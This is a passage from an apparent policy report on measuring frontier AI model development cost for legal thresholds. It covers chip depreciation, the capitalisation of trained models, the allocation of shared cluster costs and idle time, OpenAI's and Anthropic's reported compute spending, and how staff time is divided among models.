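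Changing the estimate partway through also produces odd results, because companies apply the new life only to future charges. If the invented developer switches from five years to six at the end of the second year, it has $600 million left to spread over four years. The yearly charge falls to $150 million, and an identical final run in the third year costs $55 million, compared with $60 million if the developer had used six years from the start.

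### The dispute over useful lives

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation by overestimating how long their equipment lasts. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

In April, Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument based on economic life. On this view, an asset is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its running cost and the return its investors expect. A chip can reach that point well before it stops working. The argument is that AI hardware reaches it long before the end of the five or six years assumed in the accounts.

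Cooper was not persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable, since companies with different replacement plans should assign different useful lives to their hardware. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at a conference in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. UncoverAlpha quotes an executive who told investors in mid-2026 that servers take a little under three years to break even and last at least five to six. The executive also said that customers were committing to most AI capacity for at least five years.

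The evidence on physical wear favours the companies. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud service kept the V100 for eight years. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure.

Failure rates are low too. On the Delta research cluster, operators replaced six cards in total while running 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. That is 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. Zeoli points out that the 9% annual rate critics often quote, from Meta's training of Llama 3, counts interruptions to the job. Most interruptions do not mean a dead chip, because a restart usually fixes a memory error.

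Older chips have also kept earning money. Amazon's cloud service began renting out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 the chip rented for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, so an owner still gains by running it. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029.

There is less evidence about resale prices. Rajgopal, an accounting scholar, warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. Current rents help indicate what a chip is worth, but a buyer pays for future rents, which may be lower. High rents during the shortage of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what a five-year-old chip will earn in 2031.

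Rajgopal also thinks the two sides are using different measures of value. Depreciation starts with historical cost, which is what the company paid. A chip also has an exit value (what a buyer would pay today), a replacement value (today's cost of the same amount of computing) and a value in use (what it will earn inside the company). When computing gets cheaper quickly, replacement value can fall far below the figure in the accounts while the chip keeps earning money.

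For a cost test, historical cost has the advantage that an auditor can check it against invoices, whereas value in use depends on managers' forecasts, which outsiders cannot see.

### Charging more in the early years

The 2026 evidence suggests that six years is a reasonable estimate of how long companies will use their chips, but it gives less support to charging the same amount of depreciation every year.

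Zeoli calculated the yearly earnings, after running costs, of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. It earned $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third, and he assumed about $12,000 in each of the next three. Straight-line depreciation over six years charges one sixth of the price to the first year, although almost a third of the earnings arrive then.

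An alternative called sum-of-the-years'-digits charges more of the price in the early years. For a six-year life, the accountant adds the numbers from 1 to 6 to get 21, then charges 6/21 of the price in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on. Zeoli found that this method matched the chip's earnings much more closely, but that nobody in the industry used it.

Under this method, the hypothetical developer's final run costs $93 million in the cluster's first year or $27 million in its sixth. Straight-line depreciation over the same six years gives $60 million in both cases. If depreciation instead followed the earnings in Zeoli's example, the first-year cost would be about $103 million and the model would cross the threshold.

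The choice of depreciation method matters because developers probably do much of their largest training on new chips and move older ones to lighter work. If so, straight-line depreciation assigns too little cost to training and too much to the later work. However, Zeoli's example begins during the shortage of 2023, when an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour. Rents rose again in 2026, so a chip bought in 2025 may well rent for more in its second year than in its first.

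A legislature could avoid the argument by requiring every developer to use the same useful life and depreciation method, much as Cottier and colleagues applied one depreciation rate to every company. Straight-line depreciation over five years, with no resale value, would be easy to audit. It would be wrong for some clusters, but a developer could not move a model below the threshold by changing its depreciation estimates.

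### Buildings, power equipment and leased hardware

About 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure is servers and network equipment, according to edgar.tools (2026), and the rest is mainly land and buildings. Alphabet depreciates its buildings over seven to 40 years and does not depreciate land. Amazon's table of useful lives, which edgar.tools reproduces, gives ten to thirteen years for heavy equipment and up to 40 for buildings.

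These long lives make the site a small part of a model's cost. At the electricity price used earlier, about 9 cents of the invented developer's $0.30 per chip-hour pays for electricity. Suppose the other 21 cents is depreciation on a building with a 15-year life. Extending the life to 25 years would reduce the depreciation to about 13 cents and cut the cost of the final run by $4 million.

Some equipment has parts that wear out at different rates. Cooper explains that international standards require a company to depreciate each significant part separately, while American standards do not. If $800 million of the invented developer's cluster were chips with a four-year life and $200 million were networking and racks with a ten-year life, depreciation would total $220 million a year. The final run would then cost $75 million, compared with $69 million if the whole cluster were depreciated over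 five years.

A company starts to depreciate an asset only when it is ready for use. At the end of 2025 Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress, out of $233.7 billion in property and equipment before depreciation, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. None of that construction would count in an amortised-cost test until the new sites opened, but much of it would already count in a test of cash spending.

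Leased hardware usually has a shorter accounting life than owned hardware, because a company that will return the equipment at the end of the lease spreads the cost over the lease term. If the hypothetical developer leased an identical cluster for three years at $250 million a year, its final run would cost $83 million.

Leases also affect tests that use capital expenditure. American accountants distinguish finance leases, which resemble a purchase, from operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. Microsoft counts finance leases, but not operating leases, as capital expenditure. A lease that covers most of an asset's remaining life is generally a finance lease, so the estimated life of a building affects how the company classifies its lease.

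In July 2026 Microsoft announced that it was extending the estimated lives of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, CFO Dive reported. A 15-year lease covers the whole of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* quotes the company as saying that the change would have little effect on operating income and a greater effect on capital expenditure. According to *Microsoft*, a newsletter's review of the results, the company lowered its capital expenditure forecast for 2026 to about $175 billion because of the shift and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

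Anthropic's arrangements raise the same problem for an AI developer. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that compute was the company's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion. Anthropic has also begun signing five-year leases for data centres that its partners will run, with rent of $125.2 billion excluding interest. Under a capital expenditure trigger like the one Anthropic mentioned in July 2025, whether that rent counted would depend on how the leases were classified.

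### Depreciation for tax

A company's tax return can show a very different charge for the same chips than its accounts do, because a government may allow faster deductions to encourage investment. Amazon explains, in a note reproduced in edgar.tools' *Income Taxes*, that a July 2025 law restored the option to deduct the full cost of qualifying property immediately, with effect from January 20, 2025. The law also lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately.

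If its cluster qualified, the invented developer could deduct the whole $1 billion in the first year. A threshold that used tax depreciation would then put the cost of the final run at $288 million. It would put an identical run in the second year at only $14 million, because the developer would have no hardware cost left to deduct. A law that mentions "depreciation" should therefore specify which kind.

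### Recording a trained model as an asset

Under American accounting rules, most of the cost of a new frontier model is likely to be treated as an expense rather than an asset, even though the developer may sell the model for years.

Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a guide from an accounting firm, explains that there is no American standard specifically for AI, so accountants have to choose among older ones. ASC 730 covers research and development, and generally requires a company to expense the cost. ASC 350-40 covers software for a company's own use, and allows it to capitalise some later work. ASC 985-20 covers software that a company sells, and delays capitalisation until the company has shown that it can build the product to its specifications.

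A model that customers use over the internet often falls under ASC 350-40, because they never receive a copy of the software. Under the current version of the standard, a company can start capitalising costs once it has finished preliminary work, its managers have committed the money and completion is probable. It stops capitalising when the software is ready for use.

Crowe's practical test is whether the company is finding out if an approach works or carrying out a plan it already knows will work. In fine-tuning, Crowe treats trying out datasets and settings as research, while a production run that follows a settled and documented method can be an asset. The research remains an expense even if the final model succeeds.

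The invented developer's experiments and abandoned runs are therefore expenses. The final run is harder to classify because the developer has a detailed plan by then but may not know whether the model will perform as intended until training ends.

The amendment ASU 2025-06 makes this uncertainty more important. It removes the fixed project stages from ASC 350-40 and prevents capitalisation while there is significant uncertainty about development. Novel or unproven features create such uncertainty until coding and testing resolve it. The standard setter expects the period for capitalising novel software to be short, so a developer might have little development spending left to capitalise once it has resolved the uncertainty. Companies must apply the amendment to years beginning after December 15, 2027, though they may adopt it earlier.

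Data can be accounted for differently from the computing that processes it. A company that buys data for one research project records the price as an expense if it has no other use for the data, and as an asset if it has a real plan to use the data again. Two developers could pay the same publisher the same amount and record it differently because one licence covered only a single model. The company records the cost of labelling and cleaning data for research as an expense whether or not it plans to reuse the data.

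A similar rule applies to the chips. The developer can use them for other work after a research project, so it capitalises them and counts their depreciation during the project as part of the research expense.

Company filings suggest that developers rarely capitalise their models. Alphabet's 2025 accounts describe its capitalised software development costs as not material, partly because products usually reach technological feasibility shortly before release. Amazon generally expenses its technology and infrastructure costs, which include research staff and server depreciation. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai included spending on training compute in their research and development expenses.

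Those two companies use international standards, which can make capitalisation compulsory. IAS 38 requires a company to expense research but to capitalise development once six conditions are met. The project must be technically feasible, and the company must intend to finish it and be able to use or sell the result. The company must also expect economic benefits, have the resources to finish and be able to measure the spending reliably. It cannot later capitalise spending it has already expensed.

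The conditions leave a good deal to judgement. A developer that has trained several similar models could argue that the next one is technically feasible from the start. Another could argue that every large run is an experiment until its results are known. The first would record a large asset and the second none, even if both had trained the same model.

Capitalisation also makes published research spending harder to interpret. Alphabet already combines frontier-model development with its other central activities, according to its *Item 1. Business*. A new American rule will require companies to give more detail on the pay, depreciation and amortisation within each expense category for years beginning after December 15, 2026, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. That should show how much of a company's research expense is depreciation, but not how much belongs to any one model.

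### What "spending in the year" can mean

These rules matter most for a test of annual spending. A law could count the expenses in the accounts, the cash the company paid out or the assets it added. The table extends the earlier comparison of cash and expense, in which the invented developer repeats its project in a second year without buying more chips. It leaves out share awards, assigns all the chips' depreciation to research and gives any capitalised model a life of two years after release.

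| Reading of "spending" | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid | $1,186 million | $186 million |
| Expense, with no model capitalised | $386 million | $386 million |
| Expense, with final runs capitalised | $317 million | $351 million |
| Assets added, with no model capitalised | $1,000 million | $0 |
| Assets added, with final runs capitalised | $1,069 million | $69 million |

Capitalising the final run moves $69 million of expense from the first year into later years. A company reporting under IAS 38 might therefore fall below an expense threshold that an American company with the same costs would exceed.

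Counting assets added would instead count $55 million twice, because the $1 billion already includes every chip and the capitalised final run includes $55 million of depreciation on those same chips. The test would also miss a rival that rented 120 million chip-hours at $3.00 each and paid the same cash salaries. That rival would spend $510 million a year but add no assets if it bought ordinary cloud services and capitalised nothing.

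A growing company can spend far more cash on equipment in a year than it records as an expense. Meta's quarterly figures from Hudson Labs add up to $71.9 billion in purchases of property and equipment in 2025, but $18.3 billion in depreciation and amortisation. Most of the remaining cost will appear as an expense in later years. If Meta stopped buying equipment, its cash spending would drop immediately, but its depreciation would stay high.

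The FRONTIER Act's "paid or incurred" wording avoids most of these differences, because capitalising a model would not change the total.

### Rented and owned computers in research tax credits

Research tax credits are a precedent for specifying which costs count, because governments have had to define research spending in detail. The credits also treat rented and owned computers differently.

Section 41 of the US tax code lets a company claim the federal research credit on wages, supplies and payments to others for the right to use computers in qualified research. It excludes depreciable property from supplies, so a company cannot claim the credit on the price of its own chips or on their depreciation.

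If a rival of the invented developer paid $144 million to rent the chips for its final run, and that run was qualified research, the rival could include the $144 million in its claim for the credit. The invented developer, which bought its chips, could include nothing for the hardware behind an identical run. Both companies can deduct their chip costs from taxable income, the invented developer perhaps all in the first year, so the credit is an extra benefit that favours renting.

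British rules make a similar distinction. For accounting periods beginning on or after April 1, 2023, companies can claim research relief on cloud computing and data licences. Buying a computer is capital spending, which does not qualify for that relief, but a separate allowance lets companies deduct capital spending on research in full.

A legislature could borrow parts of these definitions. Companies that claim the credits already have to link salaries and cloud bills to research projects, and tax authorities have experience checking those claims. Under the American rule, companies that rent computers from one supplier and rent similar ones out to somebody else must subtract the rent they receive, so they cannot claim for computing that they passed on to customers.

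But excluding owned computers would be a serious mistake in a cost threshold. The hypothetical developer would report no hardware cost after spending $1 billion on chips, while a startup that rented the same computing would report $144 million and be covered by the law. A legislature that borrowed the tax definition would have to add a charge for owned chips, based on either a fixed useful life or a market rent.

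## Dividing the cost of shared clusters

A fixed useful life gives the yearly cost of a whole cluster, but a threshold for one model applies only to that model's share. Over a five-year life, the hypothetical developer's chips cost $200 million a year. Power and site costs add $0.30 per chip-hour, or $46.5 million for the 155 million chip-hours the developer used, for a total of $246.5 million. Development used 120 million of those hours and customers used 35 million. Development's share of the total can range from $36 million to $216 million, depending on the allocation key.

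### Why developers share a cluster

Customers usually send far more requests in the afternoon than at four in the morning, and a developer can't save unused chip time for later. Suppose the invented developer needs 6,000 chips for customers at the busiest time of day and 2,000 at the quietest. If the cluster served only customers, 4,000 chips would be idle in the middle of every night. In a shared cluster, researchers can use them to run experiments or generate synthetic data until morning.

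The final run is less flexible, because it needs the same chips day and night. The invented developer's run takes about 143 days on 14,000 chips and leaves 6,000 chips for customers in the afternoon. When the run ends, researchers can use the 14,000 chips for post-training and for experiments on the next model.

Anthropic also spreads its work across several suppliers. Forlini reports that the company spent years building software that assigns jobs to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips at different cloud providers. This makes costs harder to divide, because an hour is worth more on some chips than on others. Suppose a developer trains for a million hours on new chips that cost $3 an hour, and serves customers for a million hours on old chips that cost $1 an hour. If it counts all hours equally, it assigns training half of the $4 million total, although the training chips cost $3 million.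 It can avoid this error by dividing the cost of each type of chip separately.

Some chip-hours serve two purposes at once. If a developer trains on its customers' conversations, the computing used to answer a customer's question also produces training data, so its cost is a joint cost. A company's internal use of its released model can also mix development with other work. An engineer might use the model to write code for the next one, while an accountant uses it to check invoices.

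### Records of who used the chips

A cluster's scheduling software normally logs who submitted each job, the number of chips, and the start and end times. Multiplying chips by time gives the chip-hours. This works well for a final run, which is one long job with some restarts, but less well for experiments, because the log may include the team but not the model it was working on. Researchers have little reason to label their jobs carefully if nobody checks the labels.

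To divide the cost of chips that answer requests, the developer needs its request records, which can separate paying customers from free users and employees. The job log may show only that a block of chips was "serving" all month, because the programs that answer requests run continuously. The type of software is also an unreliable guide, because the developer may use the same software to serve customers and to generate answers for reinforcement learning.

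Reservations show which team had a right to which chips, including chips it held but did not use. Power meters show how much electricity each server or rack drew. The readings do not identify jobs, but a developer can use them to check the job log by matching times. If a rack drew close to its maximum power for three months while the log listed it as idle, an auditor would have good reason to ask what it was running.

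### Comparing allocation keys

The table shows several ways to divide the chips' yearly cost of $200 million. Each total also includes $36 million for the power and site costs of the 120 million chip-hours used for development.

| Allocation key | Development's part of the $200 million | Development total |
|---|---|---|
| Hours used, with idle time left out | $137 million | $173 million |
| Hours reserved | $140 million | $176 million |
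| Peak demand, measured at 4 p.m. during the final run | $140 million | $176 million |
| Hours used, with idle time shared | $155 million | $191 million |
| Hours used, with development bearing all idle time | $160 million | $196 million |
| Energy | $161 million | $197 million |
| Peak demand, measured at 4 a.m. during the final run | $180 million | $216 million |
| Added power and site costs only | $0 | $36 million |

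Dividing the cost by hours used is the obvious starting point, because the developer already has the records and the result is easy to explain. But a model's cost then depends on what else the cluster was doing. With the cost of idle time shared, the final run costs $76 million. If customers had filled all the idle hours, the same run would have cost $69 million. If it had been the only job on the cluster all year, it would have cost $214 million, including the cluster's entire $200 million cost.

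Dividing the cost by hours reserved charges a team for the chips it kept from others. The figure in the table is based on customer service reserving 6,000 chips all year and development reserving the other 14,000. A manager would probably choose a reservation key because it discourages teams from hoarding chips, but it is easy to abuse in a legal test. During the final run, researchers borrow an average of 2,000 of the chips reserved for customer service, or almost 7 million chip-hours over the 143 days, and development pays only for their power and site. A developer near a threshold could reserve even more chips for customers and lend them to researchers every night.

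Dividing the cost by peak demand has a better economic justification. A developer buys enough chips for its busiest hour, so the cost of that capacity should fall on the uses that create the peak. Electricity companies often divide the cost of power stations and lines this way. But this cluster is full both in the afternoon and at night, so it has no single peak. At 4 p.m., development uses 14,000 chips and customers use 6,000. At 4 a.m., development uses 18,000 because researchers have filled the chips that customers left free. The afternoon is the better measure because customers won't wait until morning for an answer, while most experiments can wait. Even so, a single hour is an unreliable basis for dividing a year's costs.

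The energy figure assumes that a chip draws 1.1 kilowatts on average in development and 0.9 when serving customers. Energy use is a sensible basis for dividing the electricity bill, but it is harder to justify for the purchase price, because a chip waiting for data draws less power than a busy one even though nobody else can use it in the meantime.

Charging only for added cost gives by far the lowest total. It counts only the model's power and site costs, on the grounds that the developer had already bought the chips. This reasoning is right for a manager deciding whether to run one more experiment tonight, but it is seriously flawed as a measure of development cost. If customer service is charged the same way, it pays $10.5 million, development pays $36 million, and neither is charged for the $200 million spent on chips.

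The added cost of development also changes if we consider a longer period. Without any development work, the hypothetical developer could have bought 6,000 chips for its customers instead of 20,000. The other 14,000 chips, which cost $140 million a year, are therefore a cost of development. Adding this to the $36 million gives an added cost of $176 million. The $36 million figure alone is right only for a decision made after the chips were bought.

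For this developer, total development computing comes to well over $100 million under every allocation key except short-run added cost. The choice of key matters more to a company that trains on a small part of a very large cluster. Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion a year, and the company uses 9% of its hours to develop one model and 71% for customers, leaving 20% idle. The model costs $90 million if the company leaves out idle time, and about $113 million if it divides the cost of idle time in proportion to hours used.

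The choice of allocation key could also matter under the FRONTIER Act. Dividing the chips' purchase price by hours used put the invented developer's total at $960 million before share awards, just below the bill's $1 billion threshold. Dividing it by peak demand at 4 a.m. would attribute $900 million of the purchase price to development and raise the total to $1.09 billion.

### Idle chips and spare chips

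The invented developer's 20.2 million idle chip-hours cost $23 million in depreciation, a small part of the bill because the cluster was busy 88% of the time. Other developers may have much more idle time, and outsiders usually have to guess how much. 22V Research (2026), in a rough calculation for investors, assumed that Anthropic used 60% of its capacity and sold 50% to customers. If this means that customers took half of the hours in use, customers and research each used 30% of the capacity and 40% was idle. Research's share of the fixed cost would be 30% if idle time were left out, 50% if idle time were split equally between the two uses, and 70% if all of it were charged to research.

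It is better to assign the cost of idle time by its cause than by a fixed percentage. If a developer bought chips to serve customers it never got, the idle hours are a cost of selling the service. If it kept chips free for a final training run that started two months late, the idle hours are a cost of development. Large jobs also create idle time before they start. A run that needs 4,000 chips at once may have to wait for smaller jobs to finish, and the chips that become free first sit idle until the rest are available. The job log shows these chips as idle, even though they were being held for the waiting run.

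Often no single use is responsible for unused capacity. The international accounting standard for inventories, IAS 2, has a rule for the same problem in factories. A manufacturer divides its fixed costs by the factory's normal output and does not charge more to each product when production is unusually low. The cost of the unused capacity becomes an expense of the period. If 160 million chip-hours is a normal year for the invented developer, after allowing for maintenance, each chip-hour costs $1.25. The total cost of development computing is then $186 million, however busy the cluster was that year.

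This would stop a model's cost from rising because a developer lost customers. But someone has to decide what level of use is normal, and clusters of this kind are too new for anyone to have many years of experience with them. A developer could also set normal use close to the maximum and leave most of its idle time out of every model's total.

A training run's cost should include the spare chips reserved for it, even if they sit unused, because they would otherwise have been available for other work. In a large run, thousands of chips have to work in step, so one failure can stop all of them. Developers therefore keep working chips ready to replace those that fail. If 200 spares are kept ready for 100 days for a run on 10,000 chips, they take up 480,000 chip-hours, which cost about $550,000 in depreciation at the invented developer's rate. A cost test could count as spares only the chips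 that a developer reserved for one run, and treat any other unused chips as ordinary idle capacity.

### Paying for capacity before using it

A developer that rents its chips can have idle capacity too, because long contracts often require payment for a fixed block of computing. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. They compare the company to an airline that has to pay for its leased aircraft whether or not it fills the seats. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted $630 billion in computing contracts in the company's October filing and reported that 70% of it was non-cancellable.

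Under such a contract, a new training run may add almost nothing to the developer's bill, because the rent is due anyway and often includes power. A test based on short-run added cost would therefore give the run a cost close to zero, even if the developer had signed the contract mainly to train that model. Internal forecasts from the time of signing would be better evidence of what the capacity was for, but a regulator would need access to them, and plans can change a great deal in 18 months.

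The opposite problem arises when a developer runs short of capacity and has to rent more at a high price. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research page for investors. About $5 billion of that was for short-term computing, priced well above the company's long-term contracts. If a surge in customers caused the shortage, dividing the whole bill by hours used would charge part of the extra cost to research.

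Suppose the invented developer's customers need 5 million extra chip-hours, which it rents at $10 each, including power. Its bill rises by $50 million to $296.5 million. If it divides the whole bill in proportion to hours used, development's share rises from $191 million to $222 million, although development used no extra chip-hours. If it charges the extra rent directly to serving customers, development's share stays at $191 million. This seems fairer, but the developer has to know which use caused the shortage, and that could be disputed if a training run and a surge in customers came in the same week.

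### What OpenAI's accounts reveal

Companies already divide their computing bills, because their accounts have to separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI recorded $19.18 billion in research and development and $7.5 billion in cost of revenue (the direct cost of what a company sells) in 2025. The figures come from OpenAI's audited accounts, and the Financial Times independently verified them.

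The accounts also show how OpenAI classified its payments to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing. The percentages of each expense come from Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*.

| Expense in 2025 | OpenAI's total | Paid to Microsoft | Microsoft's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $6.05 billion | 81% |
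| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $527 million | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $42 million | 3% |

OpenAI therefore assigned $10.59 billion, about 62% of its $17.2 billion in payments to Microsoft, to research. It must have had some method for dividing the payments, but Zitron's figures do not include it. Zitron believes the $10.59 billion was most likely for training models. That is a reasonable guess, though the amount may also cover experiments, synthetic data and services other than computing.

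Zitron does not report where OpenAI put the cost of answering people who use ChatGPT without paying. An accountant could include it in cost of revenue, as part of running the service, or in sales and marketing, because free use attracts paying customers. The $527 million that Microsoft received under sales and marketing might include some of it. Part could even be in research, if OpenAI uses free conversations to test or train new models.

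Published profit margins do not settle the question. Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* reports that OpenAI's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of revenue, was 40% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Zitron's figures imply about 28% for 2024 and 43% for 2025. Muppidi's margins imply costs $0.4 billion lower than in the audited accounts for 2024, but $1.3 billion higher for 2025. If the only difference were that one measure included free users and the other left them out, the same measure should have shown higher costs in both years. OpenAI may have changed its classification, or the margins may come from earlier, unaudited figures.

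A law that sets a development-cost test should state directly that answering free users' queries is not development, even though it earns no revenue. Otherwise a developer could overstate its development cost by defining research as "everything that does not produce revenue", or understate it by calling large-scale testing on free users "customer service".

### What Anthropic's filing reveals

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's October 2026 filing, the company's total computing expense for the first half of the year. It does not divide this total between research and serving customers. The filing itself appears to do so, since Downing put the customers' share at less than a third.

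According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, cost of revenue, the figure for serving customers, was $2.4 billion in those six months. That is 27% of $8.945 billion, which fits Downing's account and leaves about $6.5 billion for research and anything else. Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, which cannot be part of a total of $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion may be the company's whole research and development expense, including pay, but that is a guess. The $6.5 billion is the better estimate of research computing, though it is probably a little high because some of the computing may belong under sales or administration.

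Even a confirmed division would leave out much of the information needed for a cost test. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the filing does not show how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use, so an outsider cannot tell how much idle time the research figure includes. They want AI developers to report the number of tokens they process and the cost per token, much as American oil companies report their output and the average cost of producing a barrel. That would make the cost of serving customers easier to check, and subtracting it would give a better estimate of research costs, though it would not show how much of those costs belongs to each model.

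### A monthly fee for a block of capacity

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is an example of a contract that reveals little about how a cluster is used. Cape Fear Advisors, citing SpaceX's prospectus, gives the price as $1.25 billion a month for capacity across two data-centre clusters until May 2029. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Because the fee is for capacity, the invoice would be the same whether Anthropic spent the month training models or answering customers.

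Suppose that in one month Anthropic used 60% of the chip-hours for research and 20% for customers, and left 20% idle. Research would cost $750 million if idle time were excluded, $938 million if it were split between the two uses in proportion to their chip-hours, and $1 billion if it were all assigned to research. The contract gives a reliable total, but the percentages could come only from Anthropic's job logs.

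The notice period also affects added cost. At any time, Anthropic is committed to about $3.75 billion of rent that it must pay whether or not it starts another training run. If it keeps the agreement for an extra six months only to finish a model, the whole $7.5 billion for those months is an added cost of that model. Applying a test based on added cost would therefore require deciding whether a run had caused the company to keep the contract, and a developer could almost always say that it would have kept the chips for customers.

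### The US Cost Accounting Standards

The American government has dealt with shared costs for decades as a customer. When it agrees to cover a contractor's costs, it needs to know how much of the cost of a shared factory or laboratory belongs to its order. The federal rules for this, the Cost Accounting Standards, apply to many large negotiated contracts. Small businesses and most ordinary commercial sales are exempt, so a developer that only sells agencies access to its models probably does not have to follow them.

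Standard 418 covers indirect costs, which a company cannot trace to a single contract. The company first groups these costs into pools. Costs in the same pool should relate to the work in a similar way, so that one key can divide them all fairly. The invented developer might put depreciation on the chips in one pool and electricity in another. A company with several types of chip could need a pool for each type.

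The standard then ranks the allocation keys for this kind of pool, starting with a measure of the resources each contract consumed. If that is unavailable or impractical, the company uses a measure of output, and if it has neither, a substitute that reflects consumption. For a cluster, this would put chip-hours ahead of tokens, and both ahead of a substitute such as staff numbers. A developer with good job logs could not divide its costs in proportion to revenue just because that gave a lower figure. It would probably also have to drop the $36 million figure, because the standard requires costs to follow benefit or cause, and development clearly benefited from the chips.

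Consistency matters as much as the choice of allocation key. Standard 402 requires a company to treat costs incurred for the same purpose in like circumstances consistently as either direct or indirect. A developer that charged spare chips directly to one model's final run could not put the spares for the next model into a shared pool. Large contractors must also describe their accounting practices in a written disclosure statement, and changing those practices later can change what the government pays. Rules for a cost threshold could similarly require developers to file their allocation key before training begins, when they do not yet know which key will give the lowest total.

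A related rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs government purchasing, treats unused time on partly used equipment as a normal cost of doing business if the capacity was reasonably necessary and the company could not have rented it out or sold it. Completely unused facilities that exceed a contractor's needs generally do not qualify, with exceptions such as changes in workload. Under this approach, the invented developer's idle hours would probably stay in the pool, and development computing would cost $191 million. A hall of chips that stayed switched off all year might be excluded.

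Under these rules, a developer could defend using chip-hours, energy or peak demand, because the first two measure consumption and the third does in a sense. The standards divide the costs a company actually bore, so they are useful for a test based on amortised cost but mostly unnecessary for one based on market rent. They do not define when development ends or specify how to treat a conversation that both serves a customer and trains a model.

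Enforcement would differ as well. Government auditors can examine a contractor's records because the contract gives them that right. They know to check whether the contractor assigned too much of a shared factory's cost to the government's order, since a contractor whose costs the government covers gains by doing so. A developer near a threshold gains by assigning too little of its cluster's cost to the model, so an auditor would do best to start with the chip-hours that the developer recorded as idle or as serving customers.

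## Counting staff time, share awards and work done by AI agents

The invented developer used 300 staff-years of work, which cost $150 million in cash, or $300 million with share awards. Its development computing cost $173 million at amortised prices, excluding idle time, so it spent more on staff than on computing if share awards are counted.

### Which labour costs to include

Compute-cost tests leave out labour because salaries have no cloud price, and Casper and colleagues exclude it from their definition of development. One reason to exclude labour is that pay depends heavily on location, so a developer in a city with low salaries would report a lower cost for an identical model. Another is that a cluster's software logs every job, but there is no similar record of what engineers spend their time thinking about.

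The main argument for including labour is that labour can replace computing. Suppose one developer spends $120 million on computing, and a rival builds an equally capable model with $80 million of computing and $40 million of extra research into efficient training. A $100 million threshold that counts only computing covers the first developer and exempts the second.

Excluding labour completely is also difficult. Market rent for cloud computing already includes the wages of the provider's technicians, and the price of a dataset includes the pay of whoever wrote it. Casper and colleagues count a developer's purchases, so $20 million paid to a data-labelling firm would presumably count, while $20 million in salaries for employees doing the same work would not. A developer near a threshold could therefore stay under it by hiring the labellers. A law could prevent this by counting the cost of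 producing data no matter who employs the labellers.

If labour counts, cash pay is the easiest part to measure because it is in the payroll records. Cottier and colleagues added 25% to 40% to base salaries for payroll taxes and benefits, which would be $38 million to $60 million for the invented developer. Offices, recruiters and lawyers are harder to justify as a cost of one model, since the company would need most of them anyway. If the test uses market rent, adding the salaries of data-centre staff would count the same kind of work twice.

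### Dividing people among models

Suppose the 300 staff-years came from 200 people who spent the whole year on the new model and 400 who spent a quarter of their time on it. The second group might maintain software that every model uses. The table shows what the developer could report, depending on how it divides their time.

| Method | Treatment of staff | Staff-years | Cash pay |
|---|---|---|---|
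| Accurate timesheets | Shared staff record 25% | 300 | $150 million |
| Survey | Shared staff remember 35% | 340 | $170 million |
| Headcount by main project | Shared staff belong to other projects | 200 | $100 million |
| Headcount of contributors | All 600 people counted at 20% | 120 | $60 million |
| Headcount of contributors | All 600 people counted as full-time | 600 | $300 million |

Timesheets give the most detail, but people often fill them in from memory at the end of the week or copy the previous one. Some timesheets also have no project code for shared work, such as fixing the software that restarts failed runs for every model. An engineer who spends a morning on that will probably record the time under whichever model is getting the most attention. Managers can also tell their teams which code to use, and a manager who knows that one model is close to a threshold has a reason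 to do so.

A company can survey staff once or twice a year about what percentage of their time went on each project. This costs little and can cover staff who would never keep a timesheet. But people remember the weeks before a release better than months of routine maintenance, so a survey just after a release is likely to overstate the time they spent on the released model.

Headcount is the easiest method to check, since an auditor can compare it with the company's staff list. Assigning each person to a main project works well for the 200 dedicated people, but it leaves all the shared staff out of this model's count. That reduces the model's cash pay to exactly $100 million, which does not exceed a $100 million threshold. Counting the names on a model's technical report is also flawed, because those lists credit contributions of any size. If the developer counts everyone listed as 20%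 of a staff-year, the dedicated people come to 40 staff-years instead of 200.

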